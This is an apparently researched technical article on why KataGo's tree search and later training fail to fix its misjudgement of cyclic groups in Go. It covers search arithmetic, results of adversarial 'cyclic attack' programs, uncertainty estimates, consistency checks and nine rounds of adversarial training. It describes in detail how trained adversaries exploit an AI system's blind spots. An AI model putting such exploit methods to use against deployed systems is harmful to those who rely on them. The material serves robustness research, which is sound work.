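The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. An unvisited move's bonus keeps growing as the search visits other moves, so the search eventually tries every legal move. With unlimited search, the program would play perfectly.

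A visit ends at a leaf, a position that is new to the tree, and the leaf's value goes into the average of every position on the path back to the root. After n visits the searched estimate at the root is therefore

V(root) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

where each v is one leaf's value for the player at the root. Newer versions of KataGo give less weight to leaves where the network predicts a large error of its own, but in the basic method every leaf counts equally. The average comes close to the value of the best line only because the formula sends most visits down the lines that look best.

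### A refutation with a tiny prior

In a hypothetical position, the program is considering a move that leaves its loop undefended. The opponent has one good reply, the refutation, which begins the capture. The policy treats the loop as alive, so it gives this reply a prior of 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

A move without visits has no average yet. Wu's search gives it a starting value up to 0.2 below the average of the current position, which corresponds to ten percentage points of win rate. The search first tries the refutation when the bonus makes up for this handicap:

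1.1 × 0.0005 × √(total visits) = 0.2

The square root has to reach about 364, so the search tries the refutation after roughly 130,000 visits. By then, the bonuses of the other replies are too small to matter much.

All of those visits must pass through the position where the opponent can play the refutation. If only a tenth of the search goes there, the program needs about 1.3 million visits in total. In its match against Shin Jin-seo, KataGo had time for 26,000 variations per move. The number of visits needed is also inversely proportional to the square of the prior. A reply with a prior of 0.005 gets its first visit after about 1,300 visits to the position, and one with a prior of 0.00005 after about 13 million.

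The first visit to the refutation replaces its starting value with the network's estimate of the new position. If the network still rates the loop as safe, the refutation looks no better than any other reply. Wu notes that when all values are equal, the search distributes visits roughly in proportion to the priors. The refutation would then get about one visit in 2,000.

If the first estimate is worse than those of the other replies, it gets even fewer. Wu saw this in informal tests, where a good move could get a bad first evaluation and no further search. His remedy in training is to guarantee a minimum number of visits to each move that has had at least one:

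minimum = √(2 × P(c) × total visits)

A move with a prior of 2% in a search of 1,000 visits is guaranteed about six visits. But the guarantee applies only to moves at the root, so it doesn't help the program find an opponent's reply further down the tree, where the danger to an undefended loop lies.

This also limits what training can correct, because the policy learns from the search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that low-compute searches that mostly repeat the network's initial preference may produce many positions but little new information about the policy.

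KataGo's developers have since changed several of these settings, so the figure of 130,000 illustrates the 2019 method. According to the release notes for KataGo version 1.11, the search now favours untried moves more when the moves it has tried turn out worse than expected. This change helps less with a misjudged loop, because the tried moves seem to turn out as well as expected.

### A capture several moves away

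The search can also try the first capturing move but stop before reaching the capture. Suppose the opponent must play several quiet moves before the network's estimate reflects the danger. If each of these moves has a prior of 2%, and the network rates all the positions alike until then, about 2% of the visits at each of the opponent's turns go to the right move. The share of visits that gets through m quiet moves is therefore 0.02 to the power m.

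| Quiet moves before the danger shows | Visits for each one that gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 6.25 million |
| 5 | 312.5 million |

Each additional move makes the search fifty times as long. The real numbers could be higher, because each visit adds only one position to the tree and untried moves start with a lower value. They could also be lower if the order of the moves doesn't matter, since three moves can then reach the same position in six different orders. Since version 1.11, KataGo has merged these duplicate positions so it doesn't search each one separately.

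### When mistaken leaves outnumber correct ones

Even after the search has found the capture, the win rate may hardly change. Suppose 1,000 visits have gone to the move that leaves the loop undefended. In 990 of them the opponent replies elsewhere, and the network returns +0.98. The other ten follow the refutation and return −0.98. The average is

(990 × 0.98 − 10 × 0.98) / 1,000 = +0.96

which is a win rate of 98%. If the opponent plays the refutation, the program's real chance is about 1%.

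Further visits can correct this. For the opponent, the refutation is worth +0.98 and every other reply is worth −0.98. The other replies have a bonus of only a few hundredths, so nearly all new visits to this position follow the refutation. If these visits all return −0.98 for the AI, its average reaches zero after 980 of them. Its win rate falls to 5% only after about 23,000, because the 990 mistaken leaves stay in the average.

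This assumes that the network's estimate falls immediately after the refutation. If it falls only several moves later, most of the leaves below the refutation also return +0.98 at first. The correction then has to start deep in the tree and move up through the opponent's turns one at a time.

The program also has to find a better move. Once the average for the first move falls below those for the other moves, the search turns to them, and the network again rates the loop as safe. If the next move also leaves the loop undefended, the search must find the refutation again, because the basic method does not reuse what it found after the first move.

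The life-and-death solver of Shih and colleagues shows how much searching this can take. One version of it stores local patterns with a proven result and reuses them wherever the same stones appear, whatever is on the rest of the board. The ordinary version examined 373,086 positions in the problem where it spent about 300,000 steps on a slower move. The version with stored patterns examined 12,566 positions in the same problem, and patterns it had found while searching the slower move also applied after the right one.

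Averaging works well when the errors of different leaves are independent. If a typical error is s and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average of n leaves has the variance

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If each leaf's estimate is typically off by 0.1 and the errors are independent, the average of 1,000 leaves is typically off by only 0.003. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of the average never falls below 0.07, however long the search runs. Leaves that contain the same doomed loop are likely to share a large error. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) notes that neural-network evaluations cannot be assumed to be uncorrelated or unbiased. Search methods of this kind implicitly rely on both assumptions, yet still do extremely well in practice.

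The search could instead give each position the value of its best move, so that a single refutation would count at once, but so would a single overestimate. If ten moves are equally good and their estimates have independent errors of 0.1, the one that looks best is overrated by 0.15 on average. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 search methods in more than 400 games. The version that used the best move's value rated below ordinary PUCT in all four groups of games, including the one with neural networks.

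### The cyclic attack against longer searches

Wang and colleagues measured how much search helps against the attack. Their adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096, with the patch against early passing | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, without the patch | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, without the patch | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, without the patch | 50 | 72% |

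The last two results are rough because each comes from only 50 games. The opponent's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91% at one million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million, so the games don't clearly show a difference between the two. Both results are well below the one at 4,096 visits, so more search does help. But at ten million visits, KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much as at 4,096 and still lost most of its games. Searching that much takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

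Some of KataGo's improvement came from the adversary's mistakes, because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more. The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at one million visits. Pelrine found that in five of those nine, it had trapped the loop and reached a won position, but then let the loop escape. When the adversary also simulated KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, in two of them after simulating only ten visits. With the 41 games the adversary won, that makes at least 46 of the 50 in which KataGo reached a lost position.

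With a longer search, KataGo might also win more games simply because it builds fewer loops. To test KataGo's judgement more directly, the team took ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits to a less trained version of the adversary. In each game, they picked the last position where KataGo could still win, choosing positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. They then gave KataGo more visits and noted which move it preferred.

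| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, usually by making a threat the opponent has to answer. Ten positions are a small sample, but they show that KataGo's judgement improves with search.

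The fully trained adversary partly made up for this by setting longer traps. In 25 games that it won against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 in the games at 1,600 visits. The difference is about one move by each player. In the invented example above, one more quiet move by the attacker made the search fifty times as long.

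The length of the capturing sequence is only part of the explanation. In six of the games at 1,600 visits, the capture was three moves away. KataGo did not find the winning move in any of them at 5,000 visits. It found the move in two at 50,000, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. The sixth position needed more than one million visits, and KataGo solved it at 2.5 million. A search of this size can easily reach three moves ahead, so the right moves probably had very low priors, or the network kept misjudging the positions along the way. Wang and colleagues do not report the priors.

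The team also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and had it search each with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. Under the 2019 formula, a billion visits are enough to try any root move with a prior above about six in a million. KataGo therefore probably did examine the winning moves, but it still rated other moves at least as highly. The selection favored hard positions, because KataGo had already lost from them despite a long search.

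Search seems to help more when the network has learned something about loops. After KataGo trained on loops and the team retrained the adversary in response, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. That drop is steeper than the original network's with one million visits, although the two networks faced different adversaries.

### Errors that a short search repairs

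A network can be just as confident and just as wrong about a position that search corrects almost immediately. Without search, KataGo passed too early in 247 of 250 games against the passing adversary. After its last move, its raw win-rate estimate was above 99.5% in every game, and it predicted a win by about 135 points on average when it was one move away from losing by 86.

Yet 32 visits are enough to stop this adversary, because the search needs to look only two passes ahead to reach a finished game with a counted score. Against the simple programs that play random moves or work their way around the edge, KataGo needs only about four visits.

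How far a search must look to reach a reliable answer matters in other games too. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon, where both players choose their moves at the same time and some information is hidden. Its search computes a mixed strategy for both players instead of averaging leaf evaluations as KataGo does. Yu tested it on 33 positions near the end of the game for which an exact calculation gave the correct range of values. The searched estimates fell within that range for every network, including one whose raw estimates were outside it 79% of the time. When the search looked only one turn ahead, its errors tended to follow the network's.

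The Pokémon network was too optimistic early in the game, and deeper search didn't remove the problem. In games against people, Yu measured the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The network scored 0.214 and the search scored 0.171. The search's score improved from 0.22 in the first three turns to 0.10 from the eighth turn on. Part of that improvement occurred because a nearly finished game is easier to predict, with or without search.

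### Checking the search against exact answers

For most Go positions, nobody can tell whether a longer search has brought the estimate closer to the truth. Husna and Müller avoided this by using endgame problems that a solver can work out exactly. In their 22 original problems, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play.

A strong KataGo network without search chose a winning move in 58.2% of these problems, averaged over five runs. With 100 visits of search, that rose to 73.6%. The same amount of search helped a much weaker network less, raising its rate from 40% to 43.6%.

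Husna and Müller then doubled the number of search visits ten times, to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but ended at only about 60% correct. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Each problem accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so chance could explain some of the decline, but two cases show how a longer search can go wrong.

- One problem has a single winning move. KataGo's estimate for it rose and then fell again. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to a losing move, even though that move had started with a low prior. KataGo gave White less than a 40% chance with any move, in a position that White wins.
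- In another problem, KataGo began to choose a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It gave high win rates to winning and losing moves alike.

Low priors can't explain the first case, because the search did examine the right move. The estimates further down the tree did not distinguish winning positions from losing ones, so adding more of them could not rank the moves reliably. Husna and Müller think the network had not learned the correct relative values of some endgame moves, especially in long corridors where the values are similar. These errors decide the game by half a point, so they are far smaller than the misjudgement of a loop. Husna and Müller also cite a study of chess endgames in which a network suggested the correct move but a small search replaced it with a wrong one.

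Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested their search methods against specialised programs for ten board and card games. Even with those programs on their easiest settings, the search methods scored at most 10% in nine-by-nine Go and 7% in chess. They concluded that the quality of the evaluation limits how well search can perform, and that search cannot make up for missing knowledge.

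KataGo's opening books for the nine-by-nine board show how estimates change when the search continues for years. Each book is a stored tree of positions with the program's evaluations. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), a forum post, compares the new version with the one from 2024, whose compressed data was about three fifths as large. Most opening lines rated as draws in the old book are still rated as draws, and the estimates for inferior moves have mostly moved closer to 0% or 100%. But among the millions of positions, many have flipped completely from winning to losing.

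All of these reversals seem to be relatively deep in the tree, and the author knows of no major opening line that the larger search refuted. The larger search also improved the estimates for some moves. One that had looked noticeably worse than its rivals may now be good enough for a draw, although the author warns that it could turn out to be losing again if the book grew further. The books are not exact solutions, so the new estimates could also be wrong. The author suggests investigating a disagreement by playing the two books against each other, each on the side it rates more highly, until the tactic that causes the disagreement appears on the board.

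## Whether the program can tell that it is unsure

Search would help more if KataGo concentrated it on the positions its network misjudges. To find them, the program needs a sign that an estimate is unreliable, and a win rate doesn't include one.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

In a hypothetical example, the network rates two positions at 50%. One is a close endgame of a familiar type, which each side wins about half the time. The other contains a huge capturing race of a type that hardly ever came up in training. Anyone who can count the race knows who wins it, so this 50% reflects the network's inability to judge the race rather than a balanced game.

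Researchers call this ignorance epistemic uncertainty. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) trace it to gaps in the training data, which force a network to generalise from other positions. They measure it as the variance among predictions that would all fit the data. A program that knows the rules perfectly still has this uncertainty, because its network learns value estimates from a limited number of games.

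The two kinds add up in a simple way. Let q be the win frequency that unlimited training would reveal for a position. If the network can't tell which of several values q has, its best forecast p is their average, and the variance of the result splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The average of q(1 − q) is the uncertainty about the result, and the variance of q is the epistemic uncertainty. These are 0.25 and 0 in the endgame, where q is certainly 0.5, and 0 and 0.25 in the race, where q is either 0 or 1. The win rate determines only their sum, which is 0.25 in both positions.

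At 99% the sum is just 0.0099, which leaves little room for doubt of either kind. Suppose q is 0.05 if a loop is doomed and 1 if it is safe. A consistent forecaster who estimates a 99% chance of winning can then give the doomed case a probability of only about 1%. The network's win rate would be lower if it fully accounted for the network's trouble with loops. A useful warning alongside a 99% win rate therefore has to come from a calculation that doesn't repeat the same error.

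### Predicting its own errors

Two outputs of KataGo's network, rawStWrError for the win rate and rawStScoreError for the score, are meant to provide such a warning ("St" means short-term). According to the KataGo release notes *New Neural Net Architecture!*, the analysis output has included both since version 1.12.

According to KataGo's notes on its methods, the network learns to forecast the average of the search's estimates over the next few turns of a self-play game. Its error outputs learn to predict the squared difference between that forecast and the estimates the searches then produce. They should be high in a fight that the next few moves will settle, and low in a calm position. They predict how far KataGo's estimate will soon move, which may differ from how wrong the estimate is.

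Since version 1.9, KataGo's search has used these predictions to weight its average. A leaf's weight is roughly inversely proportional to its predicted error, up to a maximum, so a position in the middle of an exchange counts for less than a settled one. According to KataGo's release notes, all the search changes in version 1.9 together gained around 75 Elo with the same networks, equivalent to winning about 61% of games against the previous version. The notes give no separate figure for the weighting.

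The weighting's effect on a misjudged loop depends on the predicted errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 visits, the network wrongly rated the loop as safe at 990 leaves, giving each a value of +0.98, and the ten leaves along the refutation each had a value of −0.98. Suppose, for simplicity, that each leaf's weight is one divided by its predicted error.

| Predicted error, mistaken leaves | Predicted error, correct leaves | Searched win rate | Further correct leaves needed to reach 50% |
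|---|---|---|---|
| Same as correct leaves | Same as mistaken leaves | 98.0% | 980 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 91.7% | 114 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 98.9% | 7,910 |

The search corrects itself more than eight times as fast if the outputs flag the mistaken leaves as uncertain, but it needs eight times as much searching if they flag the correct ones instead. The second case could well occur with a loop, because a loop that looks safe also looks calm, whereas the start of its capture looks like a fight.

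### Why the error outputs can miss the same positions

The error outputs learn from the same self-play games as the win rate and use the same internal features of the network. If the searched estimate in one of these games stays at 99% until just before a loop dies, only the last few positions before the collapse have a large error to learn from. The earlier positions train the network to predict that its estimate will stay steady. If neither copy of the program finds the capture, the estimate never collapses, and the whole game counts as predictable.

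Even when the loop does die, its rarity dilutes the lesson. Suppose the network can't distinguish 1,000 calm-looking positions. In 999 of them the estimate soon moves by 0.03 on the scale from −1 to +1, and in the last one a loop dies and the estimate moves by 1.96. The average squared error is

0.999 × 0.03² + 0.001 × 1.96² ≈ 0.0047

The square root is about 0.07, or 3.4 percentage points of win rate, compared with 1.5 points without the loop. The best single prediction rises by about two points for all 1,000 positions, so it doesn't single out the loop.

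The network might still learn to predict when its estimates are unreliable, because this is easier than counting liberties. It would only have to learn that estimates for huge, sprawling groups sometimes reverse suddenly, without working out who wins. If enough training games contained such reversals, the predicted error could rise while the estimated win rate stayed at 99%. KataGo's later networks have had more chance to learn this, because their training included cyclic positions.

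No published study seems to have measured KataGo's predicted errors on cyclic groups. The test would be easy, because KataGo already outputs these predictions. A researcher could collect positions where the cyclic group is already lost but the estimated win rate is still above 99%, then compare their predicted errors with those of ordinary positions at 99%.

### Correcting errors during the search

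KataGo also has a method that needs no prediction in advance. Its developers call it subtree value bias correction. During a search, KataGo compares the network's estimate for a position with the average estimate of the positions below it in the tree. It files the difference under a local pattern, made up of the last two moves, the stones in a five-by-five area around the latest one, and any ko restriction. When the same pattern appears elsewhere in the tree, KataGo adjusts the network's estimate:

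corrected estimate = raw estimate − λ × average difference filed under the pattern

The constant λ is below 1, so the search applies only part of the correction. Suppose the network has overrated positions after a certain corner exchange by 0.3 on average, and λ is one third. If the network rates a new position with that exchange at +0.5, the search adds it to the average as +0.4. This learning takes place within the search tree and doesn't change the network's weights.

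According to KataGo's release notes, the correction adds between 20 and 50 Elo at several thousand visits, equivalent to winning 53% to 57% of games against the uncorrected version. It suits a misjudged corner that keeps reappearing in the search tree. With a loop, the search has to find the capture before the correction can help. The danger also depends on stones all around the loop, most of them outside the five-by-five area. If the program tries a different careless move, the last two moves after the refutation also differ, so the earlier correction doesn't apply there, though later exchanges in the capture may still match.

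The release notes for KataGo version 1.16.4, from October 2025, describe an experimental cache that reuses such discoveries more directly during interactive analysis. It is off by default. If a user plays deeper into a variation until the search finds a good move it had missed, and then steps back, the search becomes far more likely to find that move from the earlier position. For a cyclic group, the user would have to suspect that the group is vulnerable and play into the variation until the search finds the capture.

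### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

Oren and colleagues' method, epistemic Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a value estimate for each leaf and a standard deviation σ, which represents the epistemic uncertainty. The search passes both back towards the root. Because one network evaluates every leaf, the errors may be correlated, so the method doesn't let σ shrink as leaves accumulate. It uses the average σ of the leaves as an upper limit, so a thousand leaves with a σ of 0.1 give the root a σ of 0.1.

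The search then chooses moves by

V + βσ + the usual exploration bonus

A positive β sends the search towards poorly known positions, and a negative β steers it away from them. Oren and colleagues propose negative values to reduce overestimates, but their experiments tested exploration, which uses positive values.

The method still needs a way to estimate σ. Oren and colleagues combine a novelty score, which measures how new a position is, with a learned forecast of the uncertainty further along the line of play. A high novelty score overrides the forecast because the forecast may be unreliable outside its training data.

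One test of the new search was writing programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction. Each program had up to ten addresses with 16 possible values each, which gave about a trillion states, and only a correct program earned a reward. On the harder of two tasks, AlphaZero with the new search found a correct program after far fewer attempts than ordinary AlphaZero. It also did much better on Deep Sea, a grid with one hidden reward where each step towards it carries a small penalty. In both tests AlphaZero benefits from finding something new, whereas a Go program in a cyclic attack has to detect that its estimate is unfounded while an opponent exploits it.

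The method has had less success in a board game. Vadocz (2024) tried it on Tak, a two-player strategy game, in *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, a bachelor's thesis supervised by two of the same researchers. Vadocz planned to measure novelty with a network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, which should copy them well on positions it has trained on and badly on others. Instead, the copying error fell at about the same pace for both kinds of position, and the number of pieces in the input affected it more than novelty did. Vadocz tried many adjustments and then gave up on this measure.

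The thesis then used two kinds of hash (a short code calculated from the board). The first gave every position its own code, so after a few moves every position counted as new. The second gave similar boards similar codes, so most early positions counted as familiar. Both made the program visit more varied positions, but neither made it stronger. The comparison is rough, since each setting had only one to three training runs.

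Both measures would work poorly for cyclic groups. Nearly every middle-game position in Go is new, whether or not it contains a loop, so an exact count would flag almost all of them. A similarity measure might flag none, because a board with an intact loop can differ from a board with a broken one by a single stone. If one of 200 stones were moved, each bit of the similarity code would still have about a 97% chance of matching. A useful detector would have to pick out the differences that matter, which the network has not learned to do for loops.

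*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) also reports that it is hard in practice to represent this uncertainty reliably with deep networks and to pass it from one position to another.

### A gate on the policy

In *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go*, Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues (2026) tried to build a program that runs on cheap graphics cards, works without search and does not confidently suggest disastrous moves. Besides a policy and a value estimate, their small four-layer transformer has a "belief head", an output meant to indicate how reliable the network's assessment of the position is. If this output signals high risk, a gate suppresses the policy's doubtful moves.

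To keep the belief head independent, the researchers stop the policy's training errors from changing the belief head's weights, so policy training can't adjust it to make the policy's preferred moves look safe. But both outputs use the same underlying layers. If those layers represent a doomed loop and a safe one the same way, the belief head can't tell them apart either. The belief head also works from an average over all 361 points, which doesn't identify the group in danger.

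The evidence is weak. The policy predicted expert moves more accurately when the belief head's error was lower, but both would normally improve with training. Yaghoubi and colleagues report 30% fewer blunders in the endgame and attribute this to better recognition of when to pass. They don't define a blunder, give the number of games, or test cyclic groups. Their training procedure teaches the network to predict recorded moves, but they don't explain how the belief head learns that a position is unreliable. Some of the training data came from KataGo, so the network could also learn KataGo's confidence about cyclic groups.

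### Warning signs from disagreement

A user can also check whether estimates that should agree actually do, for example by comparing several networks. Differences between the networks reveal errors particular to some of them, but not an error they all share. Ten networks might disagree about an unusual corner that only some of them learned well, yet all give a 99% win rate to a player whose loop is doomed. Since Leela Zero and other programs share KataGo's weakness, agreement between them is poor evidence that a loop is safe. A network trained on loops would provide a better second opinion, but its developers would have to know about the problem first.

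Replaying games from uncertain positions has a similar limit. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* uses a measure called the Label Change Rate to find uncertain positions in self-play. It plays extra games from those positions, starting with the search's runner-up moves, and combines the results into a less noisy training target. This should expose positions where one game's result was an accident. But if neither side ever plays the moves that capture the loop, the loop survives in every replay and still looks safe.

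More search reveals mistakes it can reach, as it eventually did in most of the ten test positions described earlier. But even a large search doesn't guarantee this. A later adversary trained by Tseng and colleagues used a cyclic attack to win 56% of its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits.

Changing how the search works can expose some errors sooner. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero in small mazes and then moved the gaps in the walls. Their search follows the most promising path without an exploration bonus, reuses its earlier tree and blocks paths that return to the same place. Together these changes brought AlphaZero close to optimal play with little search, though each alone helped only modestly. In the mazes, a search that follows the network's preferred path soon runs into the new wall.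 But in Go, the preferred line is often one where the opponent ignores the loop, so following it further would delay finding the error.

Sudden changes in the win-rate estimate from move to move are easy to see, but with a cyclic group they usually come only once the group is already lost. The game whose estimate reversed five times gave more warning, because the first collapse came at move 250, 23 moves before the capture. A user would still have had to trust the brief fall below 1% over the 99% estimate that followed.

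Rotating the board should not change a program's estimate of who is winning. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this and similar rules to test Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, with 400 steps of search per position. The program's estimates run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

| Change that should not affect the estimate | Positions | Estimates differ by over 0.05 | Estimates differ by over 0.5 |
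|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but severe. In one position from a master-level game, the program recommended a rook move for Black, then lowered Black's estimated chance from 68% to 0% after the move was played. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Deliberately looking for bad positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. A contradiction proves that at least one estimate is wrong, but, as Fluri and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which one. Estimates that agree can also both be wrong.

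Every Go position has eight equivalent orientations, and KataGo can average its estimates over them. If the network misjudges a shape in only one orientation, the eight estimates will differ. But a loop remains a loop in every orientation, so if Wu's overcounting hypothesis is right, the network should make much the same mistake in all eight, and averaging would not remove it.

Small edits to a board can reveal what an estimate depends on. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones that should make no difference, inside territory that already belonged to one side. They checked that the stones made no difference with a stronger "examiner" program that used 800 steps of search. Since the examiner might be fooled too, they also had it evaluate the edited board after the move it had preferred on the original board.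 They then looked for boards where the program under test played well before the edit and badly after it.

An attack that added two stones to the board made KataGo choose a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested, when KataGo used 50 steps of search. Against networks playing without search, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. In one example, KataGo could have killed a large white group, but after the stones were added it saved four of its own stones instead. Amateur players agreed that the new move was obviously worse in 90% of the examples they checked.

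Edits are the most promising of these signals for cyclic groups, because KataGo's evaluation can change completely when a neutral edit breaks the loop. But extra stones inside someone's territory usually leave the loop intact, so the mistaken estimate may not change. An edit that does break the loop might change who wins, so someone has to verify that it doesn't. Lan and colleagues leave this to the examiner. If the examiner has the same fault as KataGo, it will rate the two boards very differently and reject the pair as not equivalent, even though the fault itself causes the difference.

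## Attempts to remove the error

A warning would help the user, but the network would still misjudge the loop. Researchers have tried to correct the network itself, either by training it on more loops or by changing its architecture. Each repair made the known attacks much less effective, but whenever researchers trained a new adversary against a repaired network, the adversary found another cyclic attack that worked.

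### Starting games from loops

KataGo already started some training games from specially chosen positions, such as flying dagger variations. By 2023 these made up 14% of its games, according to Tseng and colleagues.

In December 2022 Wu added hand-written positions based on the original adversary's attack, and 0.08% of training games started from them. Online players then found other loops that KataGo misjudged. As Wu added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent, which is still very small. KataGo's training site recorded about 408,000 new training games in one week of November 2026, and 0.08% of those would be about 330 games.

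After the starting position, the games are ordinary self-play, and Wu doesn't tell the network whether the loop is alive. If both copies of the network misjudge the loop, the result can still confirm their error, so it matters how close to the capture the game starts. When the loop has only two liberties left, even a short search finds the capture, and the network learns from a correct result.

Positions further from the capture take longer to learn. Early in this training, Wu reported in RobertJasiek's thread that the latest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions a few moves before the end. He expected the learning to "propagate backward" to earlier positions over successive networks.

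Suppose, for example, that the search in training games reliably finds a capture up to four moves ahead. A network trained on these games learns to judge loops that are within four moves of capture. In the next games, the search only has to reach a position that this network judges correctly, so it detects the danger eight moves ahead. The next network learns to judge loops within eight moves of capture, and its search detects the danger twelve moves ahead. In one of Pelrine's games against JBXKata005, the loop was beyond saving 48 moves before the program resigned. At four moves per network, learning to judge that position would take twelve networks.

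The network learns from every position in a game, but the game results don't shorten this process much. For positions long before the capture, the results become reliable only after both copies have learned the later stages.

This leaves an opening for attackers. Wu thought at the time that the network was "probably still quite exploitable" by a player who made the capture inevitable long before it happened.

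After several hundred million training steps, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. But adversaries began winning again after further training. The team behind the original attack retrained its adversary against a network from May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues did the same for two later networks.

| KataGo network | Time since Wu added loops | Adversary's additional training | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
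|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 GPU-days | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 GPU-days | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo was getting worse. KataGo had improved on the original network, which still lost 72% of its games at ten million visits.

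The last row shows results after another round of repair. In February 2024 Wu added positions to KataGo's training from the December adversary's games and from the gift attack, in which the attacker sacrifices two stones. By May the December adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200. KataGo learned to resist the December adversary faster than it had the original cyclic adversary, perhaps because it had already learned something about loops.

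Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that captured larger, more oblong loops. They started from the May 2023 adversary and trained it further, using 0.7% as much compute as it took to train KataGo. The total is 9% when the training of the earlier adversaries it was built on is included. They stopped because games against longer searches had come to require a lot of compute, though the adversary's win rate was still rising.

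The December adversary had nearly always built the same shape inside the loop. Tseng and colleagues suspected that the extra training had left KataGo with fewer weaknesses, so that only a narrow attack still worked. That may be true, but the adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits. The December adversary had won only 27%, although it had trained specifically against that network and for longer. The December network therefore had a more serious weakness than its own adversary had found. An adversary's win rate is only a lower bound on how serious a weakness is.

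### Why a few examples don't cover the rest

In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that adding examples by hand had mostly worked. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still called the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make such a network reliable on all loops.

He again attributes this to the enormous variety of fights around loops. Training can cover most of them and still miss a fight in which the loop is large enough and several complications occur together.

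A network can judge nearly every kind of loop fight correctly and still lose to an adversary. If training corrected 99% of the roughly 18,500 kinds estimated earlier, about 185 would remain. A user who met a loop by chance would rarely notice a problem, but an adversary needs only one of the 185 and can play for it in every game. Once the adversary has found one that works, it has little reason to look for others, so adding that case to the training data removes one weakness but reveals almost nothing about the rest.

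This fits what happened to KataGo, though Wu gives no figures for how many positions it now judges correctly. The improvement supports his view that loops were too rare in training. But rarity alone doesn't explain why a network that has learned hundreds of loop fights still fails in one that a person would consider the same.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's main training run has to serve ordinary players, so Wu could give only a small part of it to loops. In work published at the AAAI conference in 2025, Tseng and colleagues prioritized resistance to attack. They started with the original KataGo network as the victim and the original adversary, then trained the two in turn. The victim trained until it had learned to beat the current adversary. The adversary then trained against the improved victim until it was winning again or had used up its compute budget. They repeated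 this nine times.

In each defensive round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. That 18% is 225 times the share of training games that KataGo initially started from loop positions. The adversary set up the loops itself, so nobody had to write positions by hand. In preliminary tests, the network often lost much of its general strength when self-play made up 80% or less of the training data, and it learned the defence more slowly when self-play made up 95% or more. In the chosen mixture, self-play made up 82% of the games but about 90% of the data, because the victim learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary.

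Defence took much less compute than attack. Each victim, using 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on. The nine defensive rounds took 282 GPU-days altogether, and the nine attacking rounds took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack that followed took 1,195.

The defences were rarely perfect. In the first round, the victim's win rate stopped improving after 14 GPU-days. The researchers continued training for another 47 GPU-days, hoping to reach 100%, but the victim never won consistently enough. A program as strong as KataGo should not lose even one game in a hundred to an opponent this weak at ordinary Go.

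The training data also included the games from all previous rounds, and with enough search each victim could usually beat every adversary from those rounds. The final victim largely resisted the first eight adversaries. The ninth, which trained against it, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The ninth adversary's training, counting all earlier rounds and the original adversary, used 26% as much compute as the victim's.

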